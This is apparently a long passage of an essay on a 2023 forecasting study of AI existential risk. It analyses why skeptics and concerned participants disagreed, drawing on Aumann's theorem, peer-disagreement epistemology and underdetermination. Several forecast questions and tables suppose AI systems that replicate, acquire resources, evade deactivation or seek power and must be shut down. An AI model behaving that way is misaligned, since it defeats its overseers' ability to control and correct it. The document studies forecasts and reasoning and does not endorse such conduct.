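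To find the source of the disagreement, Wesley asked another question: would Blake expect humanity to survive if an alien species arrived that was far more intelligent than people and wanted a different atmosphere? A yes would mean they disagreed about how hard people are to kill, and a no would mean they disagreed about whether AI would be like the aliens, and how soon. Blake chose neither answer, and said only that such an AI might turn out to be harmless or might not arrive this century.

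### What different starting points do

People who start from different comparisons can keep disagreeing even if they respond correctly to everything they learn. Suppose one person starts at 0.12% and another at 20%, the final medians, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, both should multiply their odds by ten. The table shows the effect of several independent pieces of such evidence.

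| Pieces of evidence | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| One | 1.2% | 71.4% | 70.2 |
| Two | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85.4 |
| Three | 54.6% | 99.6% | 45.0 |
| Four | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 |

The first piece of evidence more than triples the gap in percentage points, and the gap starts to shrink only with the third. In log odds, the gap stays at 5.3. Someone who saw only the first two steps might conclude that one side was ignoring the evidence, although both had treated it the same way. As with Tom and Ines, reassuring evidence would narrow the percentage-point gap, here to about 2.4 points.

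The participants often disagreed about how strong the evidence was, whereas the example assumes that both people agree. The median skeptic would respond to alarming findings by the evaluators almost exactly as they would to tenfold evidence. The concerned group's median would not move, because its members disagreed about what such findings would mean.

Participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth should make them more or less worried about existential catastrophe. Ten of the 22 would be more worried, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their forecast. Stella thought such growth would show that people had found a way to control powerful AI. Hank, a skeptic, thought it might leave the whole world sharing AI's inventions and therefore more vulnerable to disruption. Both groups were divided internally, so different starting points cannot be the only reason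 people would interpret the same event differently.

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that if the two groups disagreed only about facts concerning AI, people would change their minds on learning a new fact. They also note that the groups began with different assumptions and received little new evidence from discussions and online comments. Because the two months of discussion supplied mostly arguments, the small changes in the forecasts are weak evidence of a deeper disagreement. The participants' explanations and their choice of whom to believe are better evidence of one.

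### Whom each side trusts

Two of the cruxes were about whether other people would change their minds. One was whether the superforecasters' median would reach 5%, and the other was whether three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates. The table shows each group's median forecast and median value of information, the latter as a share of a perfect oracle's value.

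| Who changes their mind | Skeptics: chance | Concerned: chance | Skeptics: value of information | Concerned: value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |

Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was about people who already shared its views. The skeptics' second choice also relied on superforecasters, namely on whether 20 of the most accurate would give at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100.

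The skeptics distrusted alignment researchers more than the concerned participants distrusted superforecasters. Four of the six concerned participants who answered the question about superforecasters said they would become more worried if the superforecasters did. Most of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they would not react at all if those researchers changed their minds. (Rosenberg and colleagues give the number as seven in one place and six in another.) Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Since they could not convince Gus now, Gus would not follow them if they later changed their minds, though Gus added that it would depend on their reasons.

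Even people the skeptics trusted would have limited influence on them. If the superforecasters' median rose to 5%, the skeptics' median would rise only to 1%. This is a little surprising because nine of the 11 skeptics were themselves superforecasters from the tournament, so the question was partly about their own future opinions. The concerned group would respond more strongly. If the researchers halved their estimates, the group's median would fall to 6%, about a quarter of its starting value. Participants may have imagined that only a breakthrough in alignment would persuade three of the five researchers.

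The question about the researchers was the strongest divergent crux in the study. Learning the answer would raise the expected disagreement between Riley, a concerned participant, and Claire, a skeptic whose forecast is close to zero, by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues use the crux to show that the two groups disagree about whose opinions deserve attention. The groups do disagree about that, but the expected disagreement between Riley and Claire would rise because Claire's forecast has almost no room to fall. It would still rise by about 10% if Claire trusted the researchers as much as Riley does and would cut her odds in the same proportion if they became less worried.

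Suppose that Claire still ignored the researchers but agreed with Riley that they had a 20% chance, instead of 1%, of changing their minds. The expected rise would shrink to 0.3%. So the size of this divergent crux comes from different expectations about what the researchers will do. The skeptics who would not react at all are much better evidence of distrust.

The concerned group thought it fairly plausible that superforecasters would become more worried and that alignment researchers would become less worried. The skeptics expected neither group's level of worry to change much. This fits the skeptics' general view that things change slowly, though it could also mean that they thought the researchers were too committed to their position to abandon it.

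### Possible psychological and social explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why some people rely on theoretical arguments and others on past cases, but they mention knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible explanations. Everyone in the study accepted that both methods can fail. The concerned participants knew that people had often predicted great upheavals from technologies that turned out not to matter much, and the skeptics knew that major changes sometimes happen quickly.

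The simplest explanation for the pattern of trust is that people treated others' opinions as evidence. If someone whose reasoning you respect becomes much more worried, they have probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely than conformity, and some of the recorded reasons support them. One skeptic raised an estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence partly after hearing that someone, whose name the organisers removed, was much more worried than expected. Another skeptic raised a forecast because most other forecasts were higher. None of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that the skeptics' low numbers were the reason.

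Group loyalty would produce much the same pattern, since loyal people also follow their own side. To distinguish loyalty from using opinions as evidence, the organisers could have asked how participants would respond if they knew exactly why the researchers or superforecasters had changed their minds. Someone using opinions as evidence should then care mainly about the reason, while a loyal group member would still care who gave it. Gus's answer is closer to using opinions as evidence, but it is only one person's answer, and the organisers did not ask everyone the question.

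Training may also have contributed to the disagreement. Most of the skeptics had earned their reputations on short-range questions, where predicting little change is often correct. Many of the concerned participants researched AI safety, which depends heavily on theory because it has to consider systems that do not exist yet. Each group may have been applying a method that had worked well for it before. The study cannot test this because the organisers' selection put most of the superforecasters among the skeptics and the AI safety researchers among the concerned participants. Two of the skeptics were domain experts and several concerned participants had good forecasting records, but they are too few for a comparison to mean much. People may also choose a profession because it suits the way they already think.

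The evidence on personality is even weaker. It consists of signs that the skeptics were more conscientious and a guess by some early reviewers that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. The participants took no personality test, and differences in free time could explain the skeptics' longer hours just as well.

Motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what suits them, could affect either side. An AI safety researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible might have to find other work. A forecaster known for calm judgement might be embarrassed to predict the end of the world. Having such a motive does not show that it changed someone's forecast, let alone that the forecast is wrong.

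A proper test would give many people the same evidence and measure how much their views changed, as Bowes and colleagues did in their study of political beliefs. The 2023 collaboration could test whether people were able to restate their opponents' arguments and whether they expected near-term events to change their forecasts, but not separate the effects of loyalty, training, personality and motive.

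Different moral values are less likely to be the main cause. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mostly over causes and forecasts. However, people who share values can still reason in ways that protect their careers or friendships.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrust them in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts. The link in the 2022 tournament between worry about AI and worry about other dangers is a hint about the first question, but it reflects people's conclusions and doesn't directly measure how they reason. The answers due in 2030 will provide some evidence on the second question, but only about the short run.

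## Whether both sides can be reasonable

The participants started from different assumptions and trusted different people, but that doesn't settle whether those assumptions and that trust were reasonable. Philosophers and economists have long asked, more generally, whether two people can share their evidence and still disagree without either reasoning badly.

A disagreement is reasonable here if each person's probability estimate is a rational response to all their evidence, including the fact that the other person disagrees. This standard is stricter than blamelessness. A diner who adds up a bill carefully and gets the wrong total is blameless, but the numbers on the bill don't support that total. Reasonable disagreement also differs from tolerance, since people can agree to stop arguing while each thinks the other has misread the evidence. A reasonable person can still be wrong, because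 good evidence is sometimes misleading.

### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people cannot knowingly disagree about a probability if they meet three conditions:

- they have a common prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence they would give every possibility the same probability;
- they both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule;
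- their present probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Their figures must then be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between Tom and Ines, the hypothetical pair from the first section. Tom's figure is common knowledge, so he would give the same figure in all of them, and his average across them is that figure. The same is true of Ines. But both averages are the probability of the claim given what is common knowledge, and people with the same prior must agree on that probability, so Tom and Ines must have the same figure.

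Two people can know each other's probabilities for a claim and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an abstract example that can be restated using cards. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is a 1 or a 4. Tom learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Ines learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Tom gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and Ines gives it 1/3.

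Each can work out the other's figure, because Tom knows that Ines has not seen a 4, and Ines knows that Tom would say 1/2 whichever pair he had seen. But Ines thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Tom would not know whether she had seen a 4. So her figure is not common knowledge until they start talking.

| Announcement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tom says 1/2 | Ines learns nothing, because he would say this whatever the card was |
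| Ines says 1/3 | Both now know that Tom has ruled out the 4 |
| Tom says 1/2 again | Ines rules out the 3, because Tom would then have said 0 |
| Ines says 1/2 | They agree |

Tom changes Ines's mind by repeating himself. His second answer is informative because he gave it after hearing hers.

### How long agreement can take

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people who keep telling each other their probabilities for an event, and updating on what they hear, will eventually agree if they have a common prior and each has finitely many things to learn. For any number of rounds, there are examples in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round. Such examples are rare, however, and one round is nearly always enough.

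In a later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any finite series of stated probabilities could be the start of a rational exchange. The only exception is a series in which one person claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people say 25% four times in turn and then suddenly agree on 75%.

None of the 22 participants in 2023 gave a forecast of 0% or 100% for existential catastrophe, so their forecasts alone cannot prove that anyone was irrational. But this is a weak defence, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can explain almost any conversation by inventing private information to fit it. Real people who met Aumann's conditions would probably have agreed within days, so it is much more likely that the participants did not meet them.

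### Where the participants fell short of the conditions

The participants lacked a common prior, because the two camps started from different historical comparisons. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information must assign the same probabilities. Aumann did not insist on this, and thought his theorem might even count against it, because people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". But he did not consider this conclusive, since people can respect each other and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

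Some participants also departed from Bayes' rule, including the skeptic who thought any future change in their forecast would almost certainly be upward and the few people who contradicted themselves in their own forecasts.

The participants' probabilities were also not common knowledge in the way the theorem requires. According to Aumann, people who share their probabilities create common knowledge only if they trust each other. The skeptic Gus, for example, did not trust alignment researchers' judgement, so hearing their estimates gave Gus little reason to change position.

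Even people who trust each other may not know how much evidence supports each other's estimates. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with no idea how often a coin lands heads and try to estimate it. One tosses it once, gets heads, and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The other tosses it once, gets tails, and says 1/3. If they know that each made one toss, they both move to 1/2. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own, and they may need several more rounds to agree. A forecast of 20% or 0.12% likewise does not show whether the forecaster relied on years of research or a quick guess.

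Two people with different priors can be honest, follow Bayes' rule perfectly and know each other's figures, and still never agree. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson draw a much harsher conclusion from the theorem. In a passage on Econlib about their paper *Are Disagreements Honest?*, they say that, according to well-known theory, honest disagreement is impossible. That is too strong for the 2023 exchange, where the failure to converge does not prove that either side was irrational. That failure also leaves open whether both priors were reasonable, and whether either side should have taken the other's opinion more seriously.

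### The case for meeting halfway

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines you splitting a restaurant bill with friends. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, each of you was right about equally often. Christensen thinks you should consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

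An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as you and as likely to be right. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the "equal weight view", on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose that you and a peer judge a long series of horse races, and neither of you learns who won. If you were 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would credit yourself with about 70 correct calls and your peer with 30. It would be absurd to conclude that you were the better judge without having checked a single result.

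The view allows you to dismiss some answers. If your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can ignore it, because checking a share against the total is more reliable than mental arithmetic, whoever does it. But you cannot dismiss an answer of $45 just because you got $43. Christensen explains the difference with the rule that you must not rely on the disputed reasoning when you judge who made the mistake.

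In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports giving a hypothesis a 20% probability. One peer arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although only one of them made a mistake. If the evidence instead supports 30%, but the peers misjudge it and say 70% and 90%, they would both move to 80% and count as reasonable.

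Christensen would reply to the 80% and 20% example that even someone who has judged correctly can have good reason to doubt their judgment. Suppose a doctor works out a dose, then learns that someone had earlier given them a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. The doctor should not rely on the answer, even if they are among the 1% who calculate correctly. A peer's disagreement is a similar but weaker reason for doubt.

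Kelly agrees that the person who said 20% may have to move up a little, but denies that both people must move equally far. He defends a "total evidence view", in which a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. But both people think they have judged the evidence correctly, so they cannot tell from this view who should move further. A defender can reply that any advice to follow the evidence has this problem, because people who misread evidence rarely notice.

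Kelly's objection about the two overconfident peers seems the stronger one, and it applies to both camps. Concerned participants who compare estimates mainly with other AI safety researchers could become more confident without new evidence, and so could skeptics who compare theirs mainly with other forecasters. People outside the dispute therefore have to examine the arguments as well as count opinions.

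The philosopher Brian Weatherson notes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers such as Kelly reject it, so its defenders should follow their own advice and be less confident in it.

### Whether the two camps are peers

Elga argues that the equal weight view still allows people to hold firm opinions on politics and philosophy, because people on opposite sides of a large dispute usually don't count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment, and how important rights are. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

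Elga argues that if Ann also set aside the related questions, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgement left. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they disagree about whether mathematical ability helps with ethics. The equal weight view would then give Ann no guidance.

The AI dispute has some of the same features, because the two camps disagreed about several connected questions and about which skills help someone judge the risk. A skeptic could point to superforecasters' records on short-range forecasts, and a concerned participant could reply that knowledge of AI matters more. Neither could show that their side had the better judges without relying on something the other side disputed.

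But the camps had much more in common than Ann and Beth. Both expected powerful AI this century, and each could restate most of the other's arguments. Elga says people who share much of their outlook may well count as peers or near-peers, and must then give each other's views significant weight. By that standard, many participants probably moved too little. Elga thinks people should defer to others much more than they do.

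His view also applies within each camp, where people had fewer reasons to reject each other as peers. Two skeptics ended the project with forecasts of one in a million, while the median skeptic gave 0.12%. In log odds, those two were further from the median skeptic (7.1) than the median skeptic was from the median concerned participant (5.3). People may not report such tiny probabilities reliably, but that is another reason for those two skeptics to give weight to their colleagues' estimates.

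The skeptic who ended at 2% and the concerned participant who ended at 2.4% also have no obvious reason to reject each other as peers. Elga's example works best when people fall into two distinct groups, and these 22 participants did not.

### Why compromise does not give one answer

Suppose the median skeptic and the median concerned participant decide that they are peers and want to split the difference. Kelly takes this to mean a simple average, so an atheist who gives God's existence a 10% chance and an agnostic who gives it 50% should both move to 30%. Elga says his view does not always require averaging. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) is about how hard it is to turn the idea into a precise rule for probabilities. It starts with Christensen's restaurant example, where the right compromise seems obvious.

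The choice of rule matters a lot when forecasts are as far apart as 0.12% and 20%. The changes in brackets are in log odds.

| Rule | Compromise | Skeptic's change | Concerned participant's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10.1% | up 9.9 points (4.5) | down 9.9 points (0.8) |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | up 1.6 points (2.7) | down 18.3 points (2.7) |
| Average the "1 in 833" and "1 in 5" | 0.24% | up 0.1 points (0.7) | down 19.8 points (4.6) |

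Each result is halfway on some scale. The highest is more than 40 times the lowest, so two people could agree to give each other equal weight and still disagree about which result that implies. There is little reason to use the third rule, though people often think of small risks as "one in so many".

The organisers combined two people's forecasts of a crux by taking the geometric mean of the odds. One clear advantage of this method is that the result is the same whether the two people compromise before or after they both update on new evidence. It seems wrong for the order to matter, as it does with a simple average. Suppose both people see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The geometric mean gives 14.8% in either order, while the simple average gives 53% if they compromise first and 36% if they see the evidence first.

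However, the geometric mean gives extreme forecasts great influence. If a skeptic at one in a million replaced the median skeptic, the compromise would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%, while the simple average would hardly change. A participant could greatly lower the result by adding a few zeros after the decimal point, perhaps without much thought.

The simple average is right if exactly one of the two figures is correct and both people consider them equally likely to be. If each person instead gives the other's figure only a small chance of being correct, the skeptic's forecast changes proportionally much more. A skeptic who saw one chance in ten that 20% was correct, and nine in ten that 0.12% was, should give an overall forecast of 2.1%, about 18 times as high as before. A concerned participant who gave the skeptic's figure one chance in ten would only drop from 20% to 18%.

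A skeptic could answer that the 0.12% forecast already includes some chance that the other side is right, but that chance must have been very small. A 0.6% chance that 20% is the right figure would account for the entire 0.12%, leaving nothing for any other route to catastrophe. The median skeptic's forecast therefore makes sense only if the skeptic was more than 99% sure that the concerned participant's figure was too high.

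### One rational answer or several

Both sides might still be reasonable if the same evidence can rationally support different probabilities. The opposing view, called the uniqueness thesis, is that a given body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence in a claim rational.

Kelly considers uniqueness too strict. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a 70% chance and another, with the same evidence, gives it slightly less. If each recognises that the other's figure is also reasonable, it is hard to see why either must change their estimate. In Bayesian terms, uniqueness means there is only one rational prior. Even most Bayesians who want strict rules for priors reject that claim.

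Christensen replies that the one rational response to thin evidence may be a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If so, someone who says exactly 70% and someone who says exactly 69% are both being too precise, and neither answer is correct. The organisers asked for a single figure for each question, so participants whose real opinion was a range had to pick a number from it.

The philosopher Roger White made the best-known case for uniqueness in 2005, although he stopped short of endorsing it. He worried mainly that if the same evidence allowed two opposite conclusions, reasoning from it would be no better a guide to the truth than tossing a coin. This worry is most serious when the conclusions are outright opposites, but the median members of both camps thought that AI would probably not cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and disagreed about how unlikely it was.

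But Christensen shows that a disagreement about degree can be just as awkward. In one example, two doctors examine the same patient, and only two diagnoses are possible. One doctor gives the simpler diagnosis a 65% chance, and the other gives 65% to the diagnosis that fits the data slightly better. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is extremely painful. Could the first doctor prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion equally well? If the colleague's way of weighing evidence is generally just as accurate, the first doctor has no reason to expect to be right this time. If it is less accurate, it is not clear why the first doctor should call it equally rational.

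A government deciding on an expensive precaution has the same problem. A minister who thinks the risk is 20%, but grants that 0.12% is an equally good reading of the evidence, cannot easily justify basing spending on the 20%.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism, the view that there is sometimes more than one rational way to respond to the same evidence. People often worry about their beliefs when they realise that they would think differently if they had gone to another school or grown up in another community. Schoenfield argues that if permissivism is true, some of these worries disappear. A concerned participant who first heard about AI risk through effective altruism, and a skeptic who learned caution from forecasting tournaments, would not have to give up their views just because another career would have led them to different ones.

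A permissivist can answer Christensen's question about the doctors by saying that people must judge accuracy by their own standards, because they have no others. On this view, the first doctor trusts simplicity but cannot prove to the colleague that it is the better guide, and so has no grounds to call the colleague irrational. Christensen is not convinced, because a person who expects the future to be unlike the past is irrational even if nobody can prove the mistake to them. The 2019 essay *Persistent disagreement* approaches the same tension from the other side, pointing out how hard it is to stay confident in a belief while conceding that a peer reasonably considers it irrational.

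Philosophers have not settled whether both sides can be reasonable. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, argues that White's arguments against permissive views fail. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, argues that even if permissivism is true, in many philosophical disputes it cannot make everyone faultless.

### A gap of more than a hundredfold

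Permissivism can be true without making both sides of every disagreement reasonable. Kelly's example involves a small difference between probabilities around 70%, while the median forecasts in 2023 differed by a factor of 167. Christensen points out that even if there are several rational ways to weigh simplicity against fit, not every way is rational. When two opinions are so far apart that they would have to lie at opposite ends of the permitted range, the distance is some evidence that at least one lies outside it.

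Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises another problem for anyone near an end of the range. People are rarely sure where the range stops, so someone close to the edge should suspect they may be outside it. A figure nearer the middle would be safer. That gives both the median skeptic and the median concerned participant a reason to move toward the middle, even if neither thinks of the other as a peer.

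On the other hand, modest differences at each step can compound into a large gap, as in the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires four things to happen. Someone who gives each step a 67% probability gets about 20% overall, while someone who gives each step 19% gets about 0.13%. If they differed on each step only as much as Christensen's two doctors, at 65% and 35%, they would get 17.9% and 1.5% overall, a 12-fold gap.

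That is also the size of the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters at the start of the 2022 tournament. Under a fairly generous permissivism, both sides of the 2022 gap could therefore be reasonable, provided that differences like the doctors' are reasonable at every step. For both 2023 medians to be reasonable, it would have to be reasonable for one person to give 67% and another 19% on the same evidence four times in a row, with the same person higher each time. This is possible, especially if one basic assumption, such as how fast AI will improve, affects all four steps. But then the two people have one large disagreement about that assumption, and each needs a good reason to be so confident about it.

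Both sides therefore plausibly reasoned carefully and honestly, but it is hard to believe that their medians, 0.12% and 20%, are both fully rational responses to the same evidence. Permissivism could easily allow for the two participants who ended at 2% and 2.4%. Only a very permissive version could allow for both medians, and only an even more permissive one could allow for both the skeptics at one in a million and the concerned participant at 55%.

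## Whether the evidence underdetermines the answer

The medians of 0.12% and 20% can hardly both be right, yet neither side could show the other which one was wrong. This may be because the evidence does not settle the matter, a situation philosophers of science call underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. If someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you can work out that they did not buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

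### Three claims about the evidence

People who say that the evidence cannot settle the risk from AI may mean any of three things:

- today's evidence does not decide between the two sides;
- no evidence that arrives before the outcome could decide between them;
- either side can absorb any result by changing its background assumptions.

Underdetermination may be temporary if only today's evidence falls short, as when a look inside the shopping bag would settle the question. Permanent underdetermination is much rarer. The standard example is a pair of theories that both accept Newton's physics, one adding that the whole universe is at rest and the other that it moves at a constant speed in some direction. Philosophers call them empirically equivalent because they make exactly the same predictions, so no observation could favour either. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that even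 an apparent tie may not last, because new instruments change what people can observe.

The idea that people can reconcile any result with their beliefs goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not what. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. This led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. He thought a person could keep any belief "come what may" by changing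 enough others, if necessary by deciding that they were hallucinating.

Laudan replied that Quine had shown only what people can do, not what they can reasonably do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, for Quine, standards of good reasoning are themselves beliefs that people can revise, which makes it hard to judge his claim by an independent standard. But the 2023 participants shared enough standards for Laudan's distinction to be useful, because they all stated probabilities and accepted the same rule for keeping them consistent.

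None of the three claims settles whether both sides are reasonable. Evidence can leave a question open and still support only one estimate. If someone melts down a fair coin before anyone tosses it, no evidence will ever show how it would have landed, but everyone should still put the chance of heads at 50%. A side may also be able to fit a result into its view without being justified in doing so. People can reasonably disagree even when the full evidence settles the question, as when two detectives suspect different people because each has read a different half of the case file. And if the evidence leaves several answers open and permissivism is true, reasonable people may assign different probabilities to those answers.

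### What today's evidence leaves open

Everyone in the 2023 collaboration agreed that the evidence had not settled the outcome. It is harder to say if the evidence is enough to determine whether the risk is closer to 20% or 0.12%.

Such open evidence does not necessarily favour the higher figure, even though the median skeptic was 99.88% sure that there would be no catastrophe. A person who knows nothing about a lottery draw should still give each ticket a tiny chance. Blake, a skeptic, argued similarly that the concerned side found it too easy to imagine the terrible ones among the "nearly infinite AI futures". Riley, on the concerned side, thought that keeping human civilisation going was a "very narrow and delicate target", and that AI systems that missed it would very probably not preserve people. Without evidence about how AI systems come to have goals, a person could start by treating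 either extinction, as Blake did, or survival, as Riley did, as the special case.

There may also be possibilities that neither side has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this has happened throughout the history of science. The evidence physicists had when they accepted Newton's mechanics also supported the later theories that replaced it, which nobody had yet conceived. Other philosophers reply that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to give up a good theory, and that critics should produce an actual one. That reply is weaker here than in physics, because neither camp has a theory of advanced AI with anything like Newton's record. Stanford's argument is a reason for both sides to leave room for surprises, but it does not help them decide how many of those surprises would be deadly, the question on which Blake's call with Wesley had stalled.

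### Events that divide the sides but barely affect the risk

The two sides gave different probabilities to some events that might happen before the outcome, so their views were not empirically equivalent. The table compares the groups' median forecasts on five of the 2023 questions as rival hypotheses. The middle columns, calculated from the medians, show how much more probable each answer was under one group's forecast than under the other's. The last column gives the median value of information for each group, as a share of the value of a perfect oracle.

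| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Skeptics: chance | A yes favours the concerned forecast by | A no favours the skeptical forecast by | Value of information (concerned / skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25 times | 1.3 times | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 times | 4.5 times | 0% / 0% |
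| Developers try to shut down an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 times | 1.4 times | 0.38% / 0.04% |
| Researchers publish four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% | 4.6 times | 2.5 times | 0% / 0% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 4 times | 1.2 times | 0% / 0% |

These events could show fairly clearly which group understands the next few years better, but most would show very little about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. An event is evidence about that only if it is more likely in futures that end in catastrophe than in futures that don't. The median concerned participant put the risk at 21% whether or not AI managed to write the articles and apps.

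The same is true of most of the other questions. For 30 of the 37, the median person in either group would have found the answer less than 1% as valuable as a perfect oracle. A group could therefore be wrong on nearly all its near-term forecasts and still reasonably keep its estimate of the risk. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve any of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. It has now solved two, but by the groups' own forecasts this should barely change their estimates of the risk.

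The dispute could still be resolved, even though the events of this decade are only weakly tied to the end of the century, because the two sides also disagreed about events that would bear on the risk more directly. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by about 2045, some four centuries before the skeptics did. If people are still firmly in charge in 2080, most of the concerned group will have been badly wrong about the pace of change. So the claim that no evidence before the outcome could settle the dispute seems too strong. A more worrying possibility is that the evidence would arrive too late to act on, since if the concerned group is right, the clearest sign that AI can take control might come only when it does so.

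The outcome may not show whose estimate was better. The skeptics' median forecast implies a 99.88% probability that humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the concerned group's implies 80%. The first is only 1.25 times the second, so if no catastrophe occurs, people could still disagree about whether 20% was a sensible estimate in 2023. A catastrophe would be 167 times as probable on the concerned group's forecast, but there might be no survivors to compare the two.

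### One event read in opposite ways

Suppose evaluators find an AI system that can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Xander, a concerned participant, would be more worried, but Wesley and Zoe, who are also concerned, would be somewhat less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues list several reasons the finding might be reassuring. It could provoke governments to act. It could mean that the AI had not hidden its abilities, and so might be aligned. And if everyone survived the test, people might be able to contain such systems. Yael called the finding "a moderately doomy signal", then admitted to being confused.

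Two people can read a finding in opposite ways while agreeing about what all the underlying facts would mean. Their disagreement may look like an example of Quine's point, since a reassuring story is available for any result, but it need not be one. Suppose two forecasters, Mira and Olaf, both put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if AI lacks certain dangerous abilities, 15% if it has them and evaluators can detect them, and 40% if it has them and evaluators cannot. They disagree only about which situation they are in.

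| | Mira | Olaf |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has the abilities | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that evaluators could detect them | 90% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 8.8% | 27.5% |
| Risk if evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 15% |
| Risk if they find nothing | 6.4% | 34.5% |

Mira trusts the evaluators, so if they find signs of danger, she mostly concludes that AI is more dangerous than she thought. Olaf already expected AI to be dangerous, so he mostly concludes that the evaluators are better than he thought. She raises her estimate of the risk, he lowers his, and they meet at 15%. If the evaluators find nothing, Mira is reassured, Olaf suspects that they missed something, and the two end up further apart.

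The last row also shows why nobody who follows the rules can count every possible result in favour of their view. If a finding would make Olaf less worried, its absence must make him more worried, because his possible later estimates have to average out to his present one. The same rule committed Wesley and Zoe to becoming somewhat more worried if the evaluators found nothing. They could still break that commitment in 2030, as Kahneman and Treisman did with their own predictions, but anyone could compare what they said then with what they had written earlier.

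The participants were even more divided about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The split ran through both groups:

| | Would raise the risk | Would lower it | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Skeptics | 5 | 2 | 4 |

A year of 15%+ economic growth would probably mean that very powerful AI existed, and also that people had lived alongside it for at least a year and made money from it. Xander, who had found the evaluators' result alarming, thought growth on that scale almost certainly meant superhuman AI, so "humanity surviving a year with 15%+ economic growth" was good news and would lower the estimate to perhaps 25%. One skeptic drew the opposite conclusion, that fast growth could be a sign that AI had great influence before anyone had developed adequate controls.

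The concerned group as a whole expected to learn more from this question than from any other in the study. The group's median value of information was 8.9% of a perfect oracle's, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. Yet learning the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 5%.

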